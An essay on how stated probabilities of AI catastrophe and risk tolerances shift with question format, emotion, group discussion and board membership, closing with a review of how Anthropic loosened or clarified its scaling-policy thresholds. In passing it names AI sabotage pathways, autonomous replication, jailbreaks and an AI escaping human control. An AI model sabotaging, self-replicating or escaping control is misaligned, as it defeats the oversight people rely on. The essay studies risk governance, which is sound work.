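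People sometimes give a number when they have no estimate. Wändi Bruine de Bruin and Katherine Carman (2012) followed up on survey answers about personal risks and found that people who had said 50 percent were especially likely to mean that they had no idea. A few such answers can badly distort an average, which is a problem for a risk team that averages its members' percentages. If a tenth of a group says 50 percent and everyone else says 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 5.1 percent, more than 50 times what most of them believe. The median would still be 1 in 1,000, so a minority of people saying "fifty-fifty" could not have produced the public's high medians.

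The probabilities people state also depend on how an analyst divides up the possible outcomes. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found that these probabilities lean towards an equal split among the outcomes a question lists. They suggest that people start by treating every listed outcome as equally likely and then adjust too little. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

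A simple formula shows why this is so damaging for small probabilities. If *p* is the probability someone would give after full adjustment, *n* is the number of listed outcomes and *λ* is the share of the starting point that remains in the answer, the person reports

*r = λ/n + (1 − λ)p*

Someone who adjusts almost completely, with *λ* at 1 percent, would answer 30.2 percent for an event with a probability of 30 percent and two listed outcomes, an error nobody would notice. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the same person would answer about 0.51 percent, which is 51 times too high. With ten listed outcomes, the answer would be 0.11 percent, or 11 times too high. A yes-or-no question about catastrophe has only two outcomes, so it produces the largest error.

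Risk models also divide outcomes, usually by listing the ways a catastrophe could happen. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, for example, considers eight pathways by which an AI model might sabotage an organisation. People often give the parts of an event a higher total probability than they give the whole. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn forecasters about this error in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Someone might judge war in the next three years less likely than their separate forecasts for each year imply.

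Yet listing the pathways to an outcome can also make the outcome seem less likely, if each pathway comes with its own low probability. Psychologists call this the Unlikelihood Effect. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the original experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. But a board is small, so one or two such members could affect its decision. Safety staff who put eight small probabilities in a briefing should therefore also state the total.

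### How much weight a small probability gets

A person can write down a small probability correctly and still give it too much weight in a decision, as prospect theory predicts. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated how large this overweighting is. They asked 25 graduate students to compare gambles with sure amounts, and the typical student valued a 1 percent chance of $200 at $10, five times its average payoff. For gains, the weighting function that best fitted their choices was

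*w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)*

It gives these weights:

| Probability | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.36% |

Each time the probability falls tenfold, its weight falls only about fourfold. A safety team would have to reduce a risk's probability by a factor of about 44 to make the risk count for a tenth as much. The last two rows are extrapolations, because none of the gambles had a probability below 1 percent, and the students were thinking about money, not disasters. If the pattern holds, directors will undervalue a safeguard that cuts a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

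Overweighting also depends on attention. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, note that people mostly treat a very unlikely event as if it could not happen, but overweight it once asked to think about it. They compare this to the Heisenberg effect in physics, because asking about the probability changes how people treat it. A board might accept a 1 in 10,000 risk without comment when it appears in an appendix, but find the same figure alarming after discussing it for an hour.

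### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts have found that their forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2022 survey, one group of researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group gave a median of 10 percent for the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI systems. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The more specific description may have made loss of control easier to imagine. A larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 researchers, produced the same two medians.

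Answers to questions about dates varied even more. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When other researchers were asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations are largely collections of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. AI Impacts also found that researchers tended to give later dates when given a year and asked for a probability than when given a probability and asked for a year.

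None of these questions involved probabilities as small as 1 in 10,000, and the respondents were specialists answering questions about their own field, yet their answers still varied with the wording. Their expertise may have kept the differences small, since 5 and 10 percent are much closer than 2 percent and 1 in 30 million. But the researchers always answered in percentages, so the surveys did not test whether another format would produce a larger gap.

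### What "very low" means

Companies can avoid small numbers by using words, as Anthropic often does. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risks from AI sabotage and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research as "very low" and the risk from novel weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. The summary described all four risks as "low".

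In August, Anthropic raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The change shows that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, but not by how much. Neither the February summary nor Axios's account of the change gives probabilities for the ratings.

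The February report is more precise about severity. It prioritizes forms of sabotage that could make a global catastrophe at least 50 percent more likely. But the absolute increase depends on the starting risk. A 50 percent increase would add 0.5 percentage points to a risk of 1 in 100, but only 0.005 percentage points to a risk of 1 in 10,000.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10 percent and "exceptionally unlikely" as one below 1 percent. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each term conveyed. The participants' answers were closer to 50 percent than the official definitions, even when they could consult those definitions. In 2014, Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries. People understood the terms better when the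 sentence also gave the numerical range.

If Anthropic's readers behave the same way, some will take "very low" to mean a much higher probability than the company intends. Copying the IPCC's definitions would not solve the problem, because its lowest category covers probabilities from zero to 1 percent. A 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe would get the same label as a 1 in a million chance.

Specialists also attach their own meanings to words. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2013) built a scale marked with words and numbers for two cancer specialists in the Netherlands. They placed "improbable" at about 15 percent, based on studies of how people use the word. But the two doctors took it to mean 5 percent or less, because oncologists avoid telling patients that anything is "impossible" and say "improbable" instead. Safety researchers at one company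 could similarly come to use "low" in a way that outsiders would misunderstand.

Some people prefer to express probabilities in words because a precise number can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that replacing numbers with phrases or a few broad categories made geopolitical forecasts less accurate, and that the best forecasters' estimates lost the most information. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that the benefits of precision were especially large for very rare events. Researchers could later check the answers to these forecasting questions, so the results don't show that anyone can be equally precise about AI catastrophe.

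A label such as "low" can also mean either that the estimated probability *p* is small or that *p* is small compared with the tolerance *t*. If a company became more tolerant, it could sincerely call a risk "moderate" before the change and "low" afterward, even though the risk had stayed the same.

### Partial remedies

On a 10-centimetre linear scale from 0 to 100 percent, 1 in 10,000 lies a hundredth of a millimetre from zero. A logarithmic scale gives every tenfold step the same space, so people can mark the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 as easily as the difference between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100.

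More room on a scale for small probabilities does not guarantee better answers. Andrea Gurmankin and colleagues (2005) tested a scale that magnifies the section below 1 percent. People gave lower estimates on it than on a standard scale for both common and rare events, so it seems to have lowered their answers in general, not just helped them express small ones. The difference disappeared when the researchers told people the actual risks. The scale therefore mattered most to people with little other information, which includes anyone estimating the risk of AI catastrophe.

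Another remedy is to show people a ladder of known risks, like the list in the extinction survey. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000.

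The comparison helped her because she could reason that allergic reactions to stings probably kill more people than lightning does. It also raised her estimate, so a ladder does not always lead people to give tiny numbers. But this was one person answering one question, and Karger said he didn't know whether examples would help on average.

Peter Sandman, Neil Weinstein and Paul Miller (1994) found that people felt more threatened by a household hazard when it appeared higher on a ladder of risks, even when the risk itself was the same. A company designing a ladder for its board would therefore influence the board by choosing the top and bottom rungs. Using two ladders with different ranges would at least show how much influence that choice had.

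Comparative questions require less of people, who only have to say whether a risk is higher or lower than a reference risk instead of supplying a number. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris proposed testing this method, which researchers already use to study how people perceive brightness and loudness. One commenter, Stan Pinsent, suggested that forecasters first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down.

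There is fairly good indirect evidence for using comparisons, because people's rankings held steady in the studies of deadly illnesses and causes of death while their numerical estimates changed. But people in those studies knew something about every item they ranked. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so comparing its risk with that of lightning may be just as hard as estimating its probability. Karger suggests working up to such questions through intermediate ones, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Past data help answer that question, but technology could change the result.

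*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes fixing the probability and asking people for the outcome. For example, an analyst might ask for the number of AI deaths that has only a 0.1 percent chance of being exceeded. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) found, in a study of 1,147 people, that this approach gave more reliable answers than fixing the outcome and asking for the probability. However, its questions were about ordinary quantities, and a person who cannot tell 0.1 percent from 0.001 percent will struggle with either approach.

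Breaking an event into steps lets people avoid judging very small probabilities directly. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to happen in turn, and each has a 10 percent chance once the earlier ones have occurred. The overall probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, but nobody had to judge anything rarer than 1 in 10. However, errors in the steps multiply. If the correct probability for each step were 20 percent, the overall probability would be 1 in 625, which is 16 times higher. An analyst who adds more steps without raising the probability of each one will also get a lower overall probability, whatever the actual risk.

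Better training requires feedback, and ordinary scoring rules barely notice errors in small probabilities. The same working paper compares two rules. The Brier score used in many forecasting tournaments is 2(1 − *f*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is ln(*f*), and higher scores are better. If a rare event occurs, two forecasters would score as follows:

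| Forecast for the event | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9996 | −9.2 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2.0000 | −16.1 |

The two forecasters would receive almost the same Brier score, but the second would receive a far worse logarithmic score. Someone who had called the event impossible would receive a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts could offset. Logarithmic scoring therefore gives forecasters a strong reason to distinguish between small probabilities, but only on questions that somebody can eventually score. One proposal for extinction is to check instead whether a person's answers are consistent with one another, and to give forecasters practice in simulated worlds where the right answers are known.

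There is little direct evidence on which of these methods works best for rare events. Karger mentioned an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov in which some ways of asking produced more accurate low-probability forecasts than others. It had covered only a few hundred people at the time, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold up.

### Policing a limit of 1 in 10,000

The public's two estimates of the probability that AI causes extinction fall on opposite sides of a 1 in 10,000 limit. The estimate of 2 percent is 200 times the limit, and the estimate of 1 in 30 million is 1/3,000 of it. A regulator applying that limit would have stopped the industry based on the first estimate and seen no reason to act based on the second.

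Professional risk assessors might do much better. But suppose their answers still varied a thousandfold with the method of asking, and the best available estimate lay in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Any single answer could then be about 32 times too high or too low, since 32 × 32 is roughly 1,000. An assessor would have to report a risk below about 1 in 316,000 before anyone could be sure it was within the limit, and above about 1 in 316 before anyone could be sure it was not. Between those figures, a range that would include every risk a company and its regulator were likely to argue about, the choice of method could determine whether the risk was judged to be within the limit.

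Asking more people would not shrink this zone much, because any bias that percentages create affects everyone who answers in percentages. Formal group procedures such as Delphi address some other sources of error, but their organisers still have to choose a response format.

The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris describe a precautionary argument that if forecasters cannot tell 0.001 percent from 0.000001 percent, society should treat the smaller estimate as if it were the larger. Pinsent objected that most of the mistakes are probably overestimates, because people rarely think about anything as unlikely as 0.000001 percent and would say 0.001 percent when they meant something much smaller. If he is right, many estimates are already too high, and raising them would make them less accurate. The extinction survey cannot settle the matter, because nobody knows which of the public's two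 answers was nearer the truth.

A developer can also meet a risk limit through its choice of method, without making up an estimate. If qualified people honestly answer 1 in 1,000 when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when given a ladder of rare events, the developer can publish the second figure. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the question, the response scale and the list of examples before anyone makes an estimate. The limit would then mean "1 in 10,000 as measured by this method", much as a legal limit on vehicle emissions depends on a specified driving test.

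The tolerance may need the same treatment. A director asked for a percentage might offer 0.1 percent because it looks tiny, but might write a million if asked to complete "1 in X". No published experiment appears to have tested this on risk tolerances. If the format multiplied *p* and *t* by the same factor, their ratio and the decision would stay the same. The bias can affect the decision when the two numbers come from different methods, for example when a board sets *t* in a meeting and analysts later calculate *p* from a risk model.

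## How steady attitudes to risk are over time and in committees

A regulator could ask the same question next year, with the same response scale and list of examples, and get a different answer because the respondents might have changed their minds or been replaced. Psychologists have measured how much individuals' attitudes to risk vary over months and years, and how groups' decisions differ from those of their members. Nobody appears to have asked AI executives or regulators twice for an acceptable probability of catastrophe, so the evidence comes from other kinds of risk.

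### Self-descriptions, habits and tasks

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk taking to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Twenty-two were self-descriptions, such as people's ratings of how willing they were to take risks in general. Eight covered habits such as smoking and gambling. The other nine came from behavioural tasks, most of them with real money, such as choosing between lotteries. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated all the measures.

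Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, later pooled data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. They estimated each measure's reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error. The two studies agree that the tasks give the least steady results:

| Kind of measure | Correlation after six months (Frey and colleagues) | Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) |
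|---|---|---|
| Self-descriptions | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Reported habits | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 |

Frey and colleagues also calculated a general factor, a single score for what the measures had in common. People's scores six months apart had a correlation of 0.85, higher than for almost any single measure, which suggests that people have a lasting attitude to risk. But the factor explained almost none of the variation in the tasks. People who called themselves risk takers were hardly more likely to take risks with lotteries, and results on different tasks were barely correlated. Among the measures that Bagaïni and colleagues pooled, the average correlation between two different measures was only 0.17. A company therefore couldn't safely predict a director's tolerance for catastrophe from a personality questionnaire or from how they invest their savings.

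### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation of 0.68 sounds high, but it leaves room for large changes in individual answers. Suppose that the tolerances of a large group of directors centre on 1 in 10,000, and that about two-thirds of them lie between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The directors answer again six months later, and the centre and spread of the group stay the same. If the answers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold step counts as 1, then the standard deviation of the individual changes is

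*√(2(1 − r))*

where *r* is the test-retest correlation. When *r* is 0.68, this comes to 0.8. Since 10^0.8 is about 6.3, roughly a third of the directors would give a second answer more than 6.3 times higher or lower than their first.

| Correlation | A third of directors change their answer by more than |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3.5 times |
| 0.68 | 6.3 times |
| 0.46 | 11 times |
| 0.25 | 17 times |

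Even with a correlation of 0.85, about 58 percent of the directors would change their answer by more than a factor of two, half of them downwards. If the estimated risk were half of each director's original tolerance, those who lowered their answer by that much, about three in ten, would switch from approving to refusing. The spread in this example is invented, and the changes would be smaller if the directors' original answers were closer together.

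### Noise and real change

Random measurement error can produce a low retest correlation even when people's attitudes have not changed. For example, a task with a reliability of 0.25 will produce a retest correlation of about 0.25 among people whose attitudes have stayed the same.

Researchers can partly separate noise from real change by varying the time between measurements. Noise lowers the correlation between them even over short intervals, while real changes accumulate and lower it further over longer ones. Bagaïni and colleagues found that correlations fell markedly over longer intervals for self-descriptions and habits, but less so for behavioural tasks. This suggests that repeated results on the tasks correlate weakly mainly because the tasks are noisy.

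If the errors are independent, averaging repeated answers removes much of the noise. The reliability of an average of *k* answers is

*kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)*

where *ρ* is the reliability of one answer. Nine repetitions would raise a reliability of 0.25 to 0.75. The remedy may work less well in practice, because when Frey and colleagues combined several lottery tasks into one score, its stability hardly improved. Noise also explains little of the disagreement between different measures. In the pooled data, differences in reliability accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in how well measures agreed.

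If a board asks each member for a tolerance only once, in one meeting, the answers will reflect random variation as well as the members' attitudes to risk. The board could then act on a number that the same members would not have given the next morning.

Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that broad self-descriptions are steadier because people can draw on many remembered episodes, while answers to narrow questions depend more on whatever comes to mind that day. Some of the steadiness may also come from people having a fixed self-image, which may not match how they act.

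Specific questions can still get very steady answers if people have a habit to report. Self-reported smoking had a reliability of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for self-reported risks in the ethical domain. Smokers know roughly how much they smoke, but a director asked for the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe has no habit to consult. The director could sincerely describe themselves as cautious for twenty years while naming 1 in 1,000 in January and 1 in 20,000 in June.

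### Shocks, emotion and persuasion

Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales (2018) compared the answers about risk that clients of an Italian bank gave before and after the 2008 financial crisis. The clients had become substantially more averse to risk, including those who had lost no money. The economists suspected that fear was the cause, so they showed some students a gruesome scene from a horror film. These students then avoided risk more than students who had not seen it.

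Disasters can make people more cautious or less. Lisa Cameron and Manisha Shah (2015) found that Indonesian villagers who had recently been through a flood or an earthquake took fewer risks in an experiment with real money. But Chie Hanaoka, Hitoshi Shigeoka and Yasutora Watanabe (2018), who had survey answers from before and after Japan's 2011 earthquake, found that men in the harder-hit places became more willing to take risks. These conflicting results make it hard to predict whether a serious AI incident would make a board stricter or more lenient.

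Different emotions can also push people's estimates in opposite directions. Jennifer Lerner and colleagues (2003) surveyed 973 Americans in the months after the September 11 attacks. The researchers prompted some to feel angry and others afraid, and the angry group gave lower estimates of future risks than the frightened group. After a cyberattack that used an AI model, an angry director and a frightened one could read the same report and disagree about *p* before discussing *t*.

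Persuasion can change views on AI risk within an hour or so. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on the danger of superhuman AI. He talked for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of identical surveys taken before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

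Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 completed both surveys. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The change was greatest among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, of whom 9 raised their answer and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their answer and 2 lowered it. If boards behave similarly, a single briefing would sway a new director or a recently appointed official more easily than a colleague who already knew the arguments.

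The survey measured risk estimates, not tolerances, and people who hear a new argument may have good reason to revise an estimate. The attendees had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their starting estimates were far above those of most AI researchers. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though their answers were anonymous. The researchers had no comparison group. They also did not ask again weeks later, so the change may have faded. The survey could not have detected movement around a limit such as 1 in 10,000, because its lowest answer option was "under 5%".

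### How discussion shifts a group

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared individuals and groups using a questionnaire that measures something close to a risk tolerance. In one item, an engineer can leave a secure job for a new company with an uncertain future. Respondents pick the lowest probability of the company's success, from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10, at which the engineer should move.

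Stoner's students answered alone and then discussed each item until their group agreed. On most items, the groups accepted worse odds than their members had on average. Michael Wallach, Nathan Kogan and Daryl Bem (1962) found the same "risky shift" among men and women, and it persisted when participants answered privately after the discussion. On a few items, including one about a couple with doubts about getting married, groups consistently became more cautious instead.

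Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni (1969) offered a more general explanation after studying French students. Discussion made the students more favourable to President de Gaulle, whom they already liked, and more critical of Americans, whom they already disliked. Discussion tends to move a group further in the direction its members already lean, which psychologists call group polarization. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review found support for two causes, of which the first seemed to matter more. Members hear new arguments, mostly for the side that already has more supporters, and they adjust their views to compare well with the rest of the group.

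The numbers people give can change more than their attitudes. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) had about 3,000 people read legal cases, judge them alone and then deliberate in roughly 500 mock juries of six. When jurors rated how severely a company deserved punishment on a fixed scale, discussion made high ratings higher and low ratings lower. When they set punitive damages in dollars, discussion usually raised the award. In 27 percent of cases, the jury's award matched or exceeded the highest figure any member had chosen alone.

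People can change the probability of catastrophe they accept by factors of ten, as they can a dollar award, while feeling only slightly more or less strict. Discussion might therefore shift a group's figure tenfold without any new evidence about the model. A safety committee whose members each favour about 1 in 10,000, and who mostly know arguments for caution, might settle on 1 in 100,000. A leadership team that starts from the same figure but worries mainly about losing ground to rivals might settle on 1 in 1,000.

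The participants in these experiments were strangers who judged invented cases and bore no responsibility for the result, whereas real boards have chairs, lawyers and shared histories. But federal judges in the United States, who decide real cases, show a similar pattern. Sunstein and colleagues (2006) found that judges appointed by Democratic presidents voted more liberally when they sat with two other Democratic appointees than when they sat with two Republican ones. Republican appointees likewise voted more conservatively with two other Republican appointees than with two Democratic ones. Courts assign judges to these three-member panels more or less at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from the cases. Formal procedures for collecting expert judgments are meant to limit such influence, often by having people answer privately before they talk.

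### How a board changes when its members do not

A board's tolerance can also change without anybody changing their mind. Suppose five directors approve a release by majority vote, and each votes yes if the estimated risk is within their own limit. Their limits are 1 in 100,000, 1 in 50,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000. The release gets a majority only if the estimated risk is at most 1 in 20,000, so that is the board's effective tolerance.

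The strictest director then retires, and the successor would accept 1 in 1,000. The middle limit is now 1 in 2,000, so the board tolerates ten times as much risk as before, although the four remaining directors have not changed their views. A study that retested only those four would miss the change in the board's tolerance.

A board's tolerance also depends on its voting rule. If the original board had required unanimity, its tolerance would have been that of its strictest member, 1 in 100,000, and moving to a majority vote would have raised it fivefold. The decision can also rest with fewer people. At Anthropic, two executives normally make the final decision, so replacing one of them could change the company's tolerance more than replacing one of five directors would change a board's.

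In November 2023, four directors of OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within two weeks Altman was back and three of the four had left the board. The directors had accused him of not being consistently candid with them, and they had published no acceptable probability of catastrophe, so it is unknown whether the board's tolerance changed. But an outsider who had learned the old directors' limits in October would have had to ask the new board for its limits in December.

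### Arthur Compton's three in a million

One stated limit on the risk of destroying the world seems to long predate AI. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb could start a runaway fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who headed the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. Compton is said to have decided that the project should stop if the chance of such a reaction was more than about three in a million.

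The figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who described a conversation with Compton in a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, about 17 years after the meeting. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. Buck paraphrases the limit and adds that calculation put the risk "slightly less".

Compton had published his own account three years earlier in a memoir, *Atomic Quest*. In a passage quoted in CSER's *Meet the people out to stop humanity from destroying itself*, he recalls insisting that without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea, "these bombs must never be ...". The passage contains no number, but it sounds stricter than three in a million. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, many of Buck's quotations repeat the memoir almost word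 for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected the figure. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated it in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said that Compton had never seen the calculations that settled the question. He also thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

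Bethe's statements had become firmer over the years. Time reported that he had earlier told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". New evidence may explain the change. In *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out that nobody had measured the relevant fusion reactions in 1945, so physicists could not strictly rule ignition out. Researchers at Oak Ridge measured them in the 1950s, and in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, Batzel (1975) reported new calculations showing that ignition was "completely impossible". But in a comment published in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), the historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that Bethe had tired of the subject and was playing down the worries of 1945.

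Other recollections differ even more. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, passed on an account in which Enrico Fermi put the chance of ignition as high as 10 percent. Bethe remembered Fermi jokingly offering bets on it.

The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as "one in three million", which is nine times smaller than three in a million, and describes it as the calculated odds rather than a limit. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a copy of a 2025 Guardian report, repeats the altered figure. The report describes a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. This constant is an estimate of risk, not a tolerance like the number in Buck's article, so a company could calculate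 it without deciding what value would make it stop.

Buck's article is reasonable evidence that by 1959 somebody found it natural to describe the decision in terms of a numerical limit, but weak evidence that Compton had such a limit in 1942. People tend to remember their past judgments as closer to what later happened than they were. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and the students later recalled having given higher probabilities to events they believed had occurred. Compton, or Buck, was likewise looking back, knowing that the bomb had not ignited the air. It is also suspicious that the estimate fell just below the limit, as it would if someone had chosen the limit after seeing the estimate. To establish that Compton's limit came first, historians would need a record of it written before anyone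 finished the calculation.

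## What happened to laboratory thresholds when models came near them

AI companies have left a record that historians lack for Compton. Each version of their frameworks has a date, and most of the old versions are still public, so anyone can compare what a company promised with what it did once a model came close to a threshold. The comparison is only indirect evidence about risk tolerance, because nearly all the published limits are capability thresholds. A company that learns a capability is less dangerous than it thought can raise the threshold and still accept the same level of risk.

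### How to read a revision

A revision is easier to interpret if the reader knows whether it loosened, tightened or only clarified the framework, whether a model was already near the threshold, what reason the company gave, and whether it had said beforehand that such a reason would justify a revision.

Formal amendment rules don't settle that last point. At Anthropic, a change needs a proposal from the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, and approval from the board after it consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company publishes the new version, with a list of differences, by the day it takes effect. A change of any size can meet these requirements, so a more useful test is whether an earlier version named a condition for the change and whether that condition had been met.

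A company that revises its rules because it is learning is likely to tighten some and loosen others, cite new evidence, and make many of the changes when no release depends on them. A company under competitive pressure is likely to loosen its rules and mention rivals when it explains why. A company whose tolerance is unstable would loosen its rules shortly before a decision, for reasons it could have given a year earlier.

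These patterns overlap because researchers learn most about a threshold when a model approaches it, which is often about when rivals' models approach it too. A company that set cautious first thresholds because it knew little should expect to loosen them more often than it tightens them. The table applies the classification to Anthropic, which has revised its framework more often than OpenAI or Google.

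| Version | What Anthropic changed | Direction | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Turned the autonomy threshold into a checkpoint | Looser | Models still under the lower safety standard |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that advances AI research | Tighter | Models still under the lower safety standard |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser | Seven weeks before its first release under the higher standard |
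| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from its security standard | Looser | Eight days before that release |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced the pause commitment with recommendations for the industry | Looser | Two weeks after saying that a research threshold was getting hard to rule out |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Defined "double the rate of progress" | Clarifying, towards the higher bar | Research threshold still in doubt |
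| 3.3, May 2026 | Tied the novel weapons threshold to scarce expertise | Narrower | Risk rated low, with substantial uncertainty |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Ruled that steady progress does not count as acceleration | Clarifying, towards the higher bar | One week before the date by which it had plausibly crossed the threshold |

### Anthropic's first thresholds

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, grouped protections into AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. One trigger for stronger protections was autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to spread copies of itself and keep running without human help.

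In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads to more tests and faster preparation but no longer triggers stricter protections automatically. The company explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats, and had since concluded that the capability, at the level it first chose, did not call for the stronger standard. The same revision added a threshold for AI systems that can significantly advance AI development, so it tightened the policy in one place while loosening it in another. Of all Anthropic's revisions, this one looks most like learning, because the company justified the loosening by how dangerous the capability is, not by how much danger to accept.

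The reasons for relaxing the testing rules in the same version are harder to separate. Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months and finished one round three days late. The new version allowed six months. Anthropic had also promised a sixfold margin between the models it tested and those that might be dangerous, but had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that margin. The new version dropped the margin requirement. Anthropic disclosed these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk.

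The company said the three-month schedule had made teams favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones, and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. Both explanations are plausible, and a delay of three days is trivial. Still, the company changed each rule to be closer to what it had managed to do. Outsiders had little way to tell whether a rule had proved unwise or only inconvenient, because the company made that judgement itself.

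Anthropic made two more changes shortly before May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stronger standard, known as ASL-3. In March it withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, arguing that capabilities do not come in neat levels. The promise had been about to matter in practice for the first time. The March version of the policy also added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, so it did not only loosen the policy.

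On May 14, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard had previously excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger from weapons advice came from many people getting unguarded access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a technique for defeating safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that few employees would be able to steal a model.

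The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic cited no new evidence for it and could have made it in October. Of the changes before 2026, this one looks most like adjusting a limit to fit a pending decision.

Anthropic's threshold largely held when it released Opus 4. The company weakened one part of the stronger standard, then applied the rest sooner than it strictly had to. It had not established that Opus 4 could give people with basic training significant help in making weapons. It had ruled this out for earlier models but could no longer do so, and it applied the stronger protections as a precaution. It could have used that uncertainty as an excuse to keep the cheaper standard.

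### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic had promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to pause if it could not. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that promise, which was the best-known part of the policy. Anthropic's stricter standards are now only recommendations for the whole industry.

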